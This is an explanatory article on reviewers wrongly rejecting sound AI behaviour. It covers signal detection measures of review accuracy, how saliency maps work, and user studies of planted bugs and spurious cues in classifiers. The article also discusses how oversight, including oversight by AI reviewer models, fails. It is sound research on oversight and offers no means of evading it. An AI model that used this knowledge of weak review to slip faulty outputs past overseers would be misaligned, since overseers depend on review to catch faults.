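# When human reviewers mistake sound model reasoning for a bug

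## What a false correction is and how it is measured

In human review of AI, a person checks what an AI system does and steps in when something looks wrong. The reviewer may be a radiologist reading a computer's note on a scan, a programmer checking generated code, or a paid annotator marking a chatbot's answers right or wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes such oversight compulsory for high-risk systems.

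A reviewer can err by approving faulty behaviour (a wrong approval) or by rejecting sound behaviour (a false rejection), where "sound" means correct by some standard that does not depend on the reviewer's opinion. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, sometimes override accurate outputs. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. After rejecting a sound answer, the reviewer may also relabel the example, rewrite the answer or instruct the model to reason differently. Any such label, edit or instruction is a false correction, and if the system learns from its reviewers, the correction's effects continue beyond the case that prompted it.

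Board games supply a famous example of each error, though the second is less certain. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, and at move 37 of the second game it placed a stone in open space on the fifth line. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that the move felt like a mistake to the announcers and to many of the Go players in the room. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*). In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue made a baffling move near the end of the first game of its rematch against Garry Kasparov. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told Stephanie Foo that a bug had made it play at random (Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*). Boyd (2015) relays Nate Silver's view that Kasparov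 took the move for a sign of superior intelligence, but cautions that nobody will ever fully know its effect. Kasparov's aide told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. There is good testimony that the bug occurred, but the claim that Kasparov misread it is mostly conjecture.

### Output, process and explanation

A reviewer may be judging a model's output, process or explanation, and can easily switch between them without noticing. The output is the answer, label or move. The process is the calculation inside the model that produced the output. The explanation is whatever the reviewer gets to see of that process. It might be a list of weighted words, a saliency map (a picture marking the parts of the input estimated to have most influenced the output) or a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer).

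Reviewers rarely see the process behind a model's output, so they infer it from the output and an explanation. Sterz and colleagues list "epistemic access", meaning enough understanding of the situation to know what to do and when, as one of four conditions for effective oversight. They suggest that explanations could help provide it. That is reasonable, but an explanation gives access to the process only to the extent that it matches the process.

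A model's output and its reasons can each be right or wrong. Reviewers should approve the output when both are right and reject it when both are wrong. The difficult cases are a right output reached for wrong reasons and a wrong output reached for right reasons.

A classifier can produce the right output for the wrong reasons. In a standard collection of online newsgroup posts, which researchers use to train programs that sort text by topic, some punctuation marks appear more often in one topic than in others because of how the people posting there happened to write. A classifier can therefore use punctuation as a clue to the topic. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of research in which people repair language classifiers with the help of explanations, gives this as a typical bug, since the clue works on these posts but fails on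 text from elsewhere. Somebody who checks only the labels on these posts will approve the classifier, because the labels are correct.

Sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong output, though this case is less familiar. Suppose a diagnostic model assesses a patient's symptoms properly and predicts the likelier of two diseases, but the patient has the rarer one. The model's reasoning was still as good as the evidence allowed, and a reviewer who "corrects" it because of this one patient will make it less accurate for later patients.

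In these mixed cases, whether a rejection counts as false depends on which question the reviewer was answering. "Is this label right?" and "Would you trust the way the model got there?" can have opposite correct answers for the same item. If researchers ask one question but score the responses against the other, they will mark some correct responses as errors.

An explanation that looks odd can also lead to a false correction. Suppose a program looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays, and a saliency map highlights an area near the edge of the film where no radiologist would look. The program may be relying on a marker that one hospital stamps on its films, and that hospital happens to have sicker patients. In that case, the program has a bug and needs repair. Or the program may be using the lungs and the map may be wrong, in which case the explanation method needs replacing. There may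 also be a real sign of disease near the edge that radiologists have not learned to use, in which case the reviewer needs to learn it. The map looks the same in all three cases, but changing the program is a false correction in the last two. Reviewers may be tempted to make it because the map looks like direct evidence of a fault.

### What can settle whether the model was right

To call a rejection false, someone must know, independently of the reviewer, that the behaviour was sound. Researchers also disagree about what a bug is. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that some use the word for implementation errors, as in ordinary software, while others reserve it for test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain. They themselves adopt a definition from Adebayo and colleagues (2020), under which a bug is contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model predict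 wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. The second half of that definition matters most here, because it means a model can have a bug even if every answer so far has been right. In plain terms, a bug is a defect in a model's data, training or reasoning that causes wrong outputs now or under changed conditions.

The cleanest way for researchers to know where the bugs are is to plant them. They can put wrong labels into the training data, train on too few examples, or add decoys, which are artificial marks that lead the model to predict for the wrong reason. They can also leave the model unchanged and plant errors in the material under review. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using 19 small tasks that involved recommending a business. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a modest bill. The correct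 version recommends a restaurant that meets all three demands. The planted error recommends one that is too expensive, and in a review on the same screen a customer complains about an $80 meal. The reviewers were language models, not people. The researchers also recorded whether a reviewer who rejected an error named the demand it violated, which guards against crediting a reviewer who objects to everything. The reviewers named it in 98% of the correct rejections.

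Planting has its own weaknesses. A planted error may be easier to find than a natural one. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, the evidence against the planted error was always in view, so the results do not extend to concealed errors. A model may ignore a decoy planted in its training data while the researcher believes it is using the decoy. The model may also have real defects that nobody planted, and if a reviewer objects to one, the objection will be scored as a false rejection.

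Outside the laboratory, people mostly fall back on tests. They run the code, compare the label with an answer key, or wait to see what happens to the patient. Tests cover only outputs, and only for the cases somebody thought to try. The classifier that relies on punctuation will pass any test that uses more posts from the same newsgroups. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so some correct answers fail.

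Where one exists, a proof that a program meets its specification does better because it covers every input. However, the written specification may differ from what its writer wanted. Most of what people ask of AI systems, such as a diagnosis or a summary, has no specification precise enough to prove anything about. Questions of fairness are harder still. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat unfair outputs as errors that an overseer should detect alongside inaccurate ones, and they note that this requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Two reviewers with different standards can disagree about an output without either having missed anything.

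Causal intervention is the only one of these methods that examines the process directly. The researcher changes one thing, such as a word in the input or a component inside the network, holds everything else fixed and sees whether the output changes. If the X-ray program changes its verdict when someone blanks out the hospital's marker, that is good evidence that the program was using the marker. It is not conclusive, because an X-ray with a blank patch is unlike anything in the program's training data, and that alone may change the output. If the output does not change, another part of the network may have compensated. Even a clean result would show only that the model uses a feature, not whether it should.

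*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a hard case, a model that estimated a pneumonia patient's chance of dying so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk. This pattern was really in the records, though doctors would call it backwards. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than patients without asthma.

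Whether this is a bug depends on how the model is used. It accurately described which patients died under the care they received, so a reviewer who said the data could not contain such a pattern would be mistaken. But using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, because patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that made their risk look low. None of the usual checks settles the question. More records from the same hospitals would confirm the pattern, and an intervention on the model would show only that it uses asthma, which nobody doubted. Recognizing the danger requires knowing how hospitals treat these patients, which the doctors knew but the model's inputs did not include.

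So the same edit, deleting the effect of asthma, can be a false correction in a model meant to predict deaths under current practice and a necessary repair in one meant to decide treatment. Whether the model's reasoning is sound therefore depends on its intended use, which has to be stated. The definition of a bug above covers this case with the words "under changed conditions", because conditions change when the hospital starts to act on the prediction. Doctors who object to a strange-looking pattern can also be right for a reason they can't yet put into words, so not every such objection should be counted as an error.

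### Counting verdicts

Once the faulty outputs are known, a reviewer's verdicts fit in a table with four cells: faulty outputs rejected, faulty outputs accepted, sound outputs rejected, and sound outputs accepted. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 5% of which are faulty, and rejects 80% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
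|---|---|---|
| Faulty output (50) | 40 true rejections | 10 wrong approvals |
| Sound output (950) | 95 false rejections | 855 true approvals |

Names for these cells vary. Researchers who think of the reviewer as a bug detector call a false rejection a false positive, because the reviewer reported a bug that was not there, while those who think of the reviewer as checking answers call it a false negative, because a good answer failed the check. In AI-assisted review, a false alarm is an AI critic's claim that a fault exists where there is none. An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output and reports them to a reviewer. The reviewer can still overrule the critic, so a false alarm need not end in a false rejection.

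The share of correct verdicts, here 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%, is a poor summary of the table because someone who approved everything unread would score 95%. More importantly, a single percentage combines how well reviewers can tell faulty work from sound work with how ready they are to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to studies of perception, separates the two. Langer and colleagues propose it as a framework for human oversight of AI, with sensitivity as the ability to detect errors and response bias as the tendency to report an error given the evidence the person perceives.

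In signal detection theory, every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but both kinds vary, and some sound outputs look more suspicious than some faulty ones. These impressions can be drawn as two overlapping bell curves on a scale of suspicion, with sound outputs on the left and faulty ones on the right. The reviewer chooses a point on the scale, called the criterion, and rejects every output to the right of it. Moving the criterion left catches more faults but also rejects more sound work, and moving it right does the reverse. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a standard guide to the method, that the only way to catch more faults while rejecting less sound work is to reduce the overlap between the curves.

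Let H be the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, and a reviewer who cannot tell faulty from sound at all has a d′ of 0. The number c gives the place of the criterion relative to the point where the curves cross. Negative values mean a reviewer who objects readily, positive values one who wants more evidence first.

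For the reviewer in the table, d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.12, and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.22. This reviewer distinguishes sound reasoning from flawed reasoning fairly well and leans slightly towards approval, yet 95 of the 135 rejections, about 70%, are false.

Separating d′ from c matters in practice. Quality inspectors on production lines often catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of criterion, though it looks like fading attention, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if declining sensitivity were to blame. People with equal sensitivity can also seem unequally competent. The entry on the theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes two imaginary people taking a memory test, both with a d′ of 2.0. One scores 84% correct and the other 74%, only because the second says "yes"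 much more freely. The entry also warns against testing people on items of only one kind. Someone who sees only faulty outputs and rejects them all may be an excellent judge or may reject everything, and no calculation can distinguish the two.

The design of an AI interface can change which errors people make without significantly changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those who worked alone. Their criterion, c, was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when an explanation came with it. People who explored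 the evidence without any recommendation stayed close to the unaided group. Because "yes" in this task means that a theme is present, the result concerns readiness to accept a pattern and does not measure false rejections.

Chen and colleagues directly measured false rejections by AI reviewers. They attached to each recommendation a more or less detailed account of the checks that the recommending model had supposedly carried out. The reviewers caught over 99% of planted errors whatever the account. But in the most susceptible of the five models, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% with no account to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift of criterion. That is plausible, but the formulas are less reliable at such high catch rates because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers avoid infinite values by adding half a case to every cell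 of the table, so the value of d′ depends partly on that adjustment. Regardless of the exact value, a reviewer who rejects all the faulty work and 96% of the sound work hardly distinguishes between them.

The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that these assumptions cannot be tested with yes-or-no verdicts alone. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption, and it seems particularly doubtful when people review AI answers, since sound answers to a question may resemble one another while faults range from glaring to nearly invisible. Researchers can check the assumptions by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion on a scale.

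Neither d′ nor c includes the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are faulty, and the base rate has a large effect on what an objection is worth. Suppose the developers improve the model until only 1% of its outputs are faulty, and the same reviewer goes through another 1,000. Now there are 10 faults, of which the reviewer catches 8. There are 990 sound outputs, of which the reviewer rejects 99. The reviewer's d′ and c are exactly what they were, yet the share of objections that are wrong has gone from 70% to about 93%. In general, with p as the base rate, that share is

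(1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

and for this reviewer it passes one half once fewer than one output in nine is faulty. The number of false rejections has barely moved, from 95 to 99. What has collapsed is the number of real faults left to catch, and if the developers train on these verdicts, the wrong ones weaken the training signal.

A more cautious reviewer makes fewer false corrections but also misses more faults. With d′ fixed at 2.12 and 1% of outputs faulty, a reviewer cautious enough to be right in half of their objections would catch only about a quarter of the faults. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false correction.

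Assuming that the reviewer stays the same probably understates the share of wrong objections, because the faults that survive in a better model are likely to be subtle, which would lower d′. On the other hand, reviewers who notice that faults have become rare may start to object less. The base rate p describes the items that reach the reviewer, which may not be typical of what the model produces. If a filter passes on only doubtful outputs, p rises, and the same reviewer's objections to the same model are more likely to be right.

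## Judging an image classifier by its visual explanation

A classifier can produce a strange saliency map, like the one in the chest X-ray example, without having a bug. How easily reviewers mistake the map for evidence of a bug depends on how saliency maps work and what people expect to see in them.

### How a gradient saliency map works

An image classifier turns an image's pixel values into a score for each possible class, such as "husky" or "wolf", and outputs the class with the highest score. The simplest saliency map measures how sensitive one of these scores is to each pixel.

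To make one, a researcher runs the image through the network and chooses a class, usually the one the network predicted. A program then works backwards through the network's layers, using the chain rule from calculus, to find how fast the score for that class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The saliency of pixel j is

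S_j = |∂F_k(x) / ∂x_j|

where x is the image and F_k(x) is the score for class k. Pixels in a colour image have three values each, and researchers often keep the largest of the three results. The most sensitive pixels appear brightest on the map.

Suppose brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the "husky" score by 0.02, and brightening another by the same amount lowers it by 0.03. The gradients are 2 and −3. The formula drops the minus sign, so the second pixel looks more important, and the picture doesn't show that brightening it lowers the "husky" score.

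A bright region is one where small changes would move the score, and it may not be the region that produced the score. Suppose a network's "husky" score is F(x) = min(x, 1), where x measures how clearly pointed ears appear, and a photograph has x = 2. The score is already at its maximum, so making the ears slightly clearer or fainter doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore zero, and the map leaves the ears dark. Yet painting over the ears would drop the score from 1 to 0. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that gradients are hard to interpret for confident predictions, where they are close to zero.

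A later method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a baseline image, usually all black, into the real one and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 1, the whole score. But a pixel that is already black matches a black baseline, so the method gives it a value of zero however the network uses it. A map of a black dog may therefore leave much of the dog blank.

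Two other methods often appear in user studies. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients, which removes much of the speckle from the map. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, divides the image into segments, hides different combinations of them and records how the score changes. It fits a simple linear formula to these results instead of using gradients, and the map shows the segments with the largest weights.

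All of these maps mark only regions of an image. If a dog's head lights up, the network may be responding to its shape or to the colour of its fur, and the map does not show which. It also does not show whether relying on that region is sensible. People tend to fill such gaps themselves. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation, including statements on matters the explanation did not cover. Participants over-interpreted the explanations that were easiest to understand, such as rankings of features by importance, and those who did so tended to be overconfident. The models in that study were much simpler than image classifiers, but a heat map over a photograph seems at least as easy to over-interpret.

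### Why a sound classifier can produce a strange map

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people expect, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually does. Someone looking at a saliency map can judge only its plausibility. A classifier that reasons soundly may still produce an implausible map, either because the map is unfaithful or because it faithfully shows valid cues that people don't use.

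Some unfaithfulness comes from arbitrary choices in the method. LIME has to hide parts of the image, commonly by filling each hidden segment with its average colour. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow, so hiding it this way may hardly affect the score. Filling the segments with black instead can give a different map for the same network and photograph. Gradients have a more basic problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite work by Shah and colleagues in which the gradients of ordinarily trained networks failed to indicate the features those networks relied on.

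Some methods produce maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) took a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys the network's ability to classify, so a faithful map should change. However, the map from guided backpropagation, which alters the backward calculation so that only positive signals pass through, stayed much the same while the higher layers became random. Several related methods behaved the same way. Maps from these methods are therefore not evidence for or against the network's reasoning.

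The 2022 study measured how often this sort of problem could make a sound network look faulty. Adebayo and colleagues trained pairs of networks to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays and to recognize dog breeds. In each pair, one network learned from ordinary images and the other from images with a planted signal. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group. To check that the planting had worked, they added the signal to new images and counted how often the network switched to the associated class. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

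They then put the tag on images, computed maps from both networks, and used the similarity between the two maps as their false alarm measure. A false alarm here is a misleading picture, not a report from an AI critic. A high score means that the sound network's map looks like the map of a network that relies on the tag, even though the sound network ignores it. On a scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0, the four methods they tested scored between 0.45 and 0.73 for the tag. They consider 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate resemblance. A second version of the measure compares the sound network's map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, and those scores ran from 0.41 to 0.81. Guided backpropagation had the highest score on both versions in all three tasks.

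These numbers probably overstate the danger a little. Two maps of the same image share its outlines, so some resemblance is likely whatever the networks do. The measure also doesn't test whether the maps would mislead anyone. Still, a map that highlights a hospital tag the network ignores would lead a careful radiologist to make a false correction.

Even a perfectly faithful map can look wrong. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 ImageNet-trained networks with three datasets on which parts of an image people use to recognize objects, and how. The more accurate the network, the less its strategy resembled the human one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trade-off, but it appears to describe the same study, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

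If the trend holds for current networks, reviewers who expect a classifier to look where they would will object more often as classifiers improve, even though the falling base rate will make their objections less likely to be right. But an unfamiliar strategy may still be unsound, because networks can score well on ImageNet by exploiting regularities in its photographs that don't hold elsewhere. High accuracy also doesn't require an unfamiliar strategy, since Fel and colleagues devised a training routine that made networks both more accurate and closer to humans in their strategies.

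*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that correctly detected a train. The saliency map highlighted the lines beneath the train, perhaps because the network had learned to recognize trains by their rails. Rails are a good clue in most photographs, but the same network also reported a train in a picture without one, where the map highlighted edges that resembled rails. Whether relying on rails is a bug depends on the kind of pictures the network will have to classify.

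### Can people tell a faulty classifier from a sound one?

The best-known user study of visual explanations used only a classifier that was bad by design. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

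At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After seeing LIME maps of the same predictions, only 3 did. The number who named snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. *LIMEtree* raises doubts about the snow in one of these photographs, but they do not undermine the result much, since they seem to concern a different network, and Ribeiro and colleagues had built theirs to depend on snow.

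So a map can expose a simple, visible bug to people with some training. But a student who distrusted every classifier after seeing a map would also have given the right answer, and the study could not have detected this. The study also had no group that answered twice without seeing maps, and some students may have grown more suspicious just from being asked again.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, criticize the related habit of showing study participants only examples in which the bug appears. To plant a bug in a program that sorts film reviews, they removed all the negative reviews containing the word "movie" from its training data. The program then did no better than chance on reviews with that word, but fewer than 3.3% of reviews were affected. Someone who sampled reviews at random would mostly see sound behaviour,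 which such studies leave out.

A 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues included a sound model. The study asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a program that recognizes ten breeds of dog. Participants saw photographs with the program's predictions and explanation maps, then rated whether they would recommend the program for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One version of the program had no planted bug. Another had learned to associate each breed with a background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The other versions were trained on random labels, had a randomized final layer, or were shown breeds they had never seen.

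The sound program got a median rating of 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. The faulty program, which relied on backgrounds, got 2, 2 and 3. People could therefore tell the programs apart to some extent with the first two kinds of map, though some still recommended the faulty one. They could not do so with integrated gradients. Changing only the kind of map lowered the sound program's average rating from about 3.9 with gradient maps to 2.8 with integrated gradients, slightly below the 3.1 that the faulty program received with the same maps.

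This is some of the most direct evidence that an explanation can turn people against sound behaviour. However, a rating of 3 indicates uncertainty rather than rejection. No group rated the programs without maps, so it is unclear whether integrated gradients lowered the ratings or the other two kinds of map raised them. When programs made obvious mistakes, participants relied mainly on the predicted labels and paid little attention to the maps. Adebayo and colleagues suggest this may be because people can recognize dog breeds themselves.

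The 2022 study added a group without explanations. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and again asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the researcher names in advance. The researchers warned some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The median ratings were as follows:

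| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, and that with one, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model. That is a fair summary if a reviewer's job is to stop faulty models. The maps look a little better in the table if the question is whether people could tell the models apart. Without explanations or a warning, both models got a 4. With SmoothGrad, the sound model stayed at 4 and the faulty one dropped to 3. The list of training images didn't help people tell them apart, since every rating in that row is a 3.

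Among people who saw no explanation, those who had been warned gave the sound model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who had not. Both groups gave the faulty model a median of 4. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so the difference may be due to chance. But we would expect this pattern if the warning made people more willing to object without giving them a way to find the fault.

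*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters that some explanations may detect a spurious signal even when it is unknown. It proposes another way to test them, by comparing explanations from faulty models with those from sound ones. This could support the claim that the maps contain useful information. However, a human reviewer usually has only one model and has to judge from its map alone whether something is wrong.

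### When the explanation changes the verdict on an output

Explanations can also make people more or less likely to accept an individual answer. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems* (Nourani et al., 2019) comes closest to isolating the effect of implausible explanations. Non-experts saw an image classifier with explanations that either made sense by human standards or did not. Those who saw explanations that made little sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of how accurate it actually was. The study did not compare a sound model with one that had a planted bug, and it does not show how many correct answers people would reject because of an implausible explanation.

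Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Their two experiments, with 349 people in total, used a network that reads handwritten digits. Some participants saw each answer with the three most similar images from the network's training data, while others saw it with unrelated images. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the answer was correct. The study had no separate bug-free model, but it included both right and wrong answers, so it could in principle have detected people rejecting right answers as well as accepting wrong ones.

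In the first experiment, wrong answers got an average rating of 1.82 with the similar images and 1.62 without them. Right answers got 4.73 and 4.67, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, wrong answers got 1.40 with the images and 1.24 without them, and right answers got almost the same rating either way.

The reason seems to be that the examples make the mistake understandable. In one case the network read a 6 as a 0, and the training images included zeros that looked like sixes. Someone who sees them may feel that the network did what its training taught it. That is a reasonable judgment about the process, but the question was about the answer, which was wrong. The shift was small, and even with the examples people firmly disagreed with the wrong answers. Ratings of right answers hardly changed, but this is not very reassuring about false rejections,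 because nearly everyone can read a digit and ratings of 4.7 suggest people had little doubt. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow would not have that certainty.

### Do the maps help people understand the classifier?

A reviewer who misunderstands how a classifier works may object to reasoning the classifier never used. Several experiments have tested people's understanding by asking them to predict what a classifier will do.

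Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 crowd workers photographs that a network had misclassified. The workers saw the correct label and had to guess which of five wrong labels the network had chosen. Some also saw five saliency maps made with three methods. In the first experiment, people with maps guessed correctly 73% of the time and people without maps 81%. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs for both conditions and kept the two groups of workers separate. People with maps then guessed correctly 63% of the time and people without maps 73%.

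The maps did the most harm when the network had confused objects that look alike or had relied on the surroundings, such as when it predicted a shower curtain because the photograph showed a bathroom. Shen and Huang offer several possible reasons, including that the maps may work poorly on images the network gets wrong. Every prediction the network made in the study was wrong, and the workers knew this, so the results cannot show how often people reject correct predictions.

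Alqaraawi and colleagues got a more favourable result from a slightly different task. They asked 64 people whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph, after showing them 12 similar photographs with the network's answers. People who saw saliency maps for these examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant, and guessing would have given about 50%. The network made real mistakes, but the researchers did not compare it with a bug-free network or ask people to judge it.

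The two results are compatible because the studies used different methods to produce their maps, and guessing the label of a known mistake is a different task from predicting whether a network will succeed. Neither study could establish how faithful its maps were, so people may have performed poorly because the maps were unfaithful or because they misread them.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how faithful the explanation was. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. For one group, a heat map highlighted exactly that stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it overlapped the stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants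 predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

People with fully correct maps predicted 69% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.5% for people whose maps were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the benefit was gone when maps were 70% correct. The drop between 100% and 70% correctness was clear, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%.

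Accurate maps did not guarantee understanding either. Some people with fully correct maps did very well, while others did hardly better than chance. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 people with these maps named the right one, and 31 described a wrong one. With maps that were 55% correct, 2 of 48 people got it right, but 37% of the group said they understood how the AI worked.

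The simulated AI was always right, so all of its behaviour was sound. Participants were not asked to approve or reject it, so there is no false rejection rate. But many of them held a definite, mistaken belief about how a sound system worked, and if they had reviewed its reasoning, they would have been judging a rule it did not follow. The curves were deliberately unfamiliar, to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge. With photographs, people can often work out the right answer for themselves, which may protect them from a bad map or hide that they have not understood it.

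### How far the evidence goes for each error

The evidence on wrong approvals is fairly good. Visual explanations can reduce them when the bug is visible and people have some idea what to look for, as in the wolf study and in the group that used TCAV with a warning. Reviewers who have no such idea become less enthusiastic about a faulty model but often don't reject it. Hidden bugs are harder to catch. In the 2022 tests, maps did not reliably reveal that a network relied on a blurred background, even to researchers who already knew this. Explanations can also cause some wrong approvals by making mistakes look reasonable, though the effect was small in the digit experiments.

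False rejections have been studied much less. In the two dog-breed studies, most groups leaned towards recommending the sound model, which suggests that seeing a map does not routinely lead people to reject a sound classifier. Neither study reports what share of participants rejected it, so there is no error rate to compare with the 10% in the invented example of the 1,000 outputs. The one-point drop with integrated gradients and the results of Nourani and colleagues both indicate that a strange explanation makes people think less of sound behaviour. Other evidence is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which incorrect explanations increased trust and others in which nonsensical ones reduced it.

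The dog-breed studies were also an easy test for avoiding false rejections. People know what dogs look like, so a network that recognizes them by their heads and coats will often produce a map that makes sense. It is harder to avoid rejecting an accurate network that relies on a valid cue unfamiliar to its reviewers, and Fel and colleagues' results suggest that such networks will become more common as networks improve. None of these studies measured false rejections in that case, which would require mixing such networks with others that rely on planted shortcuts, ensuring that both kinds produce equally odd maps, and seeing whether people can tell the networks apart.

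## Correcting a model through its explanations

In most of the saliency-map studies, people could judge a classifier but not change it. Explanatory debugging lets them do both. The system makes a prediction and explains it, the user corrects whatever looks wrong, and the system updates and makes new predictions. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call their version of this loop explanatory interactive learning.

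Reviewers correct explanations mainly because correcting labels cannot fix every bug. If a program diagnoses a patient correctly because of a marker on the X-ray, the reviewer has no wrong label to change but can still tell the program to ignore the marker. In Teso and Kersting's scheme, the user does nothing when the prediction and the explanation are both right. When the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. When the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts of the input that should not have counted. The scheme does not account for a user who objects when the prediction and the explanation are both right. The system receives that objection in the same form as a useful one and trains on it in the same way.

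### EluciDebug

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the idea with EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, here hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word occurs in the messages already in each folder and estimates

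P(w | c) = (p_wc + F_wc) / Σ_v (p_vc + F_vc)

where F_wc is the number of times word w occurs in folder c, p_wc is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, and the sum runs over all the words v. Normally p_wc is 1, which keeps the probability of an unseen word above zero. To classify a message, the program multiplies together the probabilities of its words for each folder, multiplies the result by that folder's share of the filed messages, and picks the folder with the higher total.

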